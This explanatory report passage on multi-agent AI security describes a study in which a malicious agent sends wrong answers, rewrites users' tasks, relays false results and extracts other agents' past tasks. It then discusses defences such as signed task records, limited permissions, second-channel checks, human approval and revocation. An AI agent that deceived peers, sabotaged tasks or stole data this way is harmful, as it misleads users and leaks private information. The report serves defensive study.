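Reviewing a tool takes judgement and resources, which favours a specialised reviewer, but keeping the record of approved tools takes little of either, so several organisations can share that job. A sensible compromise is to let a reviewer decide what to approve but not change the record alone. This wouldn't correct a bad review, but it would make secret changes to the record much harder.

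### Removing the orchestrator

One possible way to avoid the dangers of a hub is to have agents work without one. In November 2026, Laws, Lazou and colleagues tested a system with no orchestrator in *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition*. Each agent does the part of a task it can handle, then chooses another agent for the rest. The last agent returns the answer to the user.

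One of the four agents was malicious. It could see the task, the work so far and the other agents' advertised skills. It could send any message, refuse work or delay it, but it couldn't forge messages from others or collude with another attacker. The researchers tried 13 attacks on 20 tasks, five times each. Each task required facts that were divided among the agents. The table shows some of the results for tasks that reached the malicious agent.

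| What the malicious agent does | Measure | GPT-6.1 Sol | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a wrong answer to the user | Correct answers lost | 100% | 100% |
| Rewrites the user's task | Correct answers lost | 100% | 100% |
| Passes on a false intermediate result | Correct answers lost | 46% | 86% |
| Pads the task with extra text | Input tokens used | 7.7 times normal | 1.5 times normal |
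| Tells the others to send all work through it | Time taken | 2.7 times normal | 3.2 times normal |
| Asks another agent for its past tasks | Text recovered | 94% | 55% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, because an agent that can answer the user directly can always answer wrongly. They also exclude tasks that never reached the attacker. In the first attack with GPT-6.1 Sol, 71% of the relevant tasks reached the attacker, which therefore spoiled about 71% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. The Qwen figures for lost answers are less precise, because that model solved the task in only 38 of 100 runs without an attack.

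The proposed defence is a signed record of the whole task. The user signs the request, a deadline and a list of permitted agents. Each agent then signs its own step together with a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter or remove an earlier step without being detected. The extra computing time was negligible. Four of the 13 attacks broke these rules, and the next agent could detect them immediately. For the others, a language model read the record afterwards and named a culprit.

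On average, the defence identified the malicious agent in 98% of cases, far above the 25% expected from a random guess among four agents. Its precision was 83%, mostly because a broken rule implicates both the sender and the receiver, one of which is innocent. But the researchers told the model that exactly one agent was malicious and required it to name one. The test therefore doesn't measure a false-positive rate, and in an honest run the model would accuse an innocent agent. A user would also need a reason to request an audit, and may not have one after a theft of past tasks, because the answer is often still correct.

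Removing the orchestrator didn't remove the problem, because each agent has an orchestrator's power over a task while handling it. In MADBench, where an honest orchestrator compared the answers, one corrupt debater changed only about 15% of the correct answers. The two tests used different tasks, so the gap between their results doesn't show exactly how much an honest orchestrator helps. The decentralised system also still needs a registry of skills, a store of public keys and a trusted auditor, all of which are hubs.

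Its one advantage is that an attacker can affect only the tasks it receives. In a network of thousands of agents, that would probably be a small share of the total, unless the attacker advertised skills that attracted a lot of work.

### Permissions limited to the task

Whichever design a company chooses, it can limit what a deceived agent can do. For the Lisbon trip, the payment software could allow only one payment, of up to €900, to the hotel's verified account by the end of the day. A compromised orchestrator could still book a bad room, but it couldn't empty the user's account.

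Enforcing limits in software would have helped in MADBench, because the compromised orchestrator couldn't have got honest agents to open a file they couldn't access.

Permissions don't prevent harm done through permitted actions, as the leak from the simulated staff database showed. In the tests of coding agents behind a malicious router, a list of approved domains and packages stopped fewer than half of the harmful calls. Tight limits can also block legitimate work. On Ant Group's coordination service, a capability check stopped almost a quarter of tasks from finishing.

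### A second channel for important actions

An agent can confirm the price and account through a channel that doesn't pass through the hub before it pays. For example, the payment agent could ask the hotel directly, using an address it stored before the booking began. It couldn't rely on an address from the orchestrator, because a compromised orchestrator could supply a false one.

There seems to be little direct evidence of how well this works for AI agents, but a simple calculation shows the potential. Suppose the hub gives false details for 3% of payments, the second channel is also wrong 3% of the time, and the two fail independently. If the software pays only when they agree, then out of 1,000 payments:

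- At most about 1 goes ahead with false details, compared with 30 without the check.
- About 58 are put on hold because the two channels disagree.

Half of those 58 would have been correct, so the check causes unnecessary delays. If both channels depend on the same name server or router, most of the benefit could disappear. The check makes sense for payments, deletions and releases of private data, but not for every hotel search.

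### Human approval

A person can serve as the second channel, but only if the approval request shows what will happen. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that a harmless-sounding label such as "Update customer record" can hide a direct change to a live database. With several agents, the approval screen may show the first agent's plan but not the payment that another agent will make as a result.

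They also expect users to tire of approval requests sooner when several agents are involved, since a job that passes through five agents can produce five requests. Some systems approve a request automatically if nobody answers in time, so an attacker could get one approved by submitting it on a Friday evening. Rejecting unanswered requests is safer, but urgent work may then have to wait until Monday.

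These arguments are based on how such systems work, not on measurements of how often people approve harmful actions. Whatever that rate is, the amount and payee shown to the user should come from a source outside the hub. Otherwise, the user may approve a false invoice that looks normal.

### Rapid revocation

Once someone discovers a compromised agent, the damage depends on how quickly others stop trusting it. A compromised Provider in SAGA can falsely confirm a revocation, so Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru include a test for this in their audits. An auditor registers an agent, revokes it, and then tries to contact it. If the Provider ignores a share *α* of revocations at random and the auditor runs the test every *δ* seconds, the average time to detection is:

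*δ* / *α*

An auditor that runs a test every 15 seconds would take an average of 50 seconds to detect a Provider that ignores 30% of revocations, and 25 minutes to detect one that ignores 1%. A Provider that protected only one malicious agent from revocation might never fail the test. Owners should therefore also check from an ordinary account that their own revocations have worked.

Expiring tokens are a useful backup because they work even if a revocation gets lost. A token that lasts an hour gives a compromised agent at most one more hour of access through that token. However, reducing the lifetime from a day to an hour means up to 24 times as many renewals, and each one goes through the Provider. That is a serious problem if the Provider uses the Byzantine-tolerant design, which has much lower capacity.

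Revoking a hub is more disruptive because it also stops every agent that depends on it. Companies need to decide beforehand who may revoke one and what the agents will use instead. On 3 December 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents, with tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

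### Who is responsible

Governments place responsibility on every organisation involved. In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* adds that the guidance covers risks from components and integrations, which would include a registry or router that another company runs.

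A company that uses agents therefore can't leave their security entirely to its suppliers. This especially applies to tool descriptions, because several toolkit developers rejected reports of poisoning and considered preventing it someone else's job.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's version of the agencies' guidance, recommends never giving agents broad or unrestricted access and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, this would rule out an assistant that handles passport details and payments, so many companies will probably accept more risk than the agencies recommend.

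In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, CISA and the NSA, listed ten practices for incidents that have already begun. The practices are voluntary and cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

Following a published security framework may still leave gaps. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems and concluded that none covered a majority of the threats in any category. Yet they gave the best one, from the security non-profit OWASP, an overall score of 65.3%, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They also used generative AI to help draw up the list of threats. The scores are therefore a rough guide at best, and a company would do better to check a framework against the hubs its own agents depend on.
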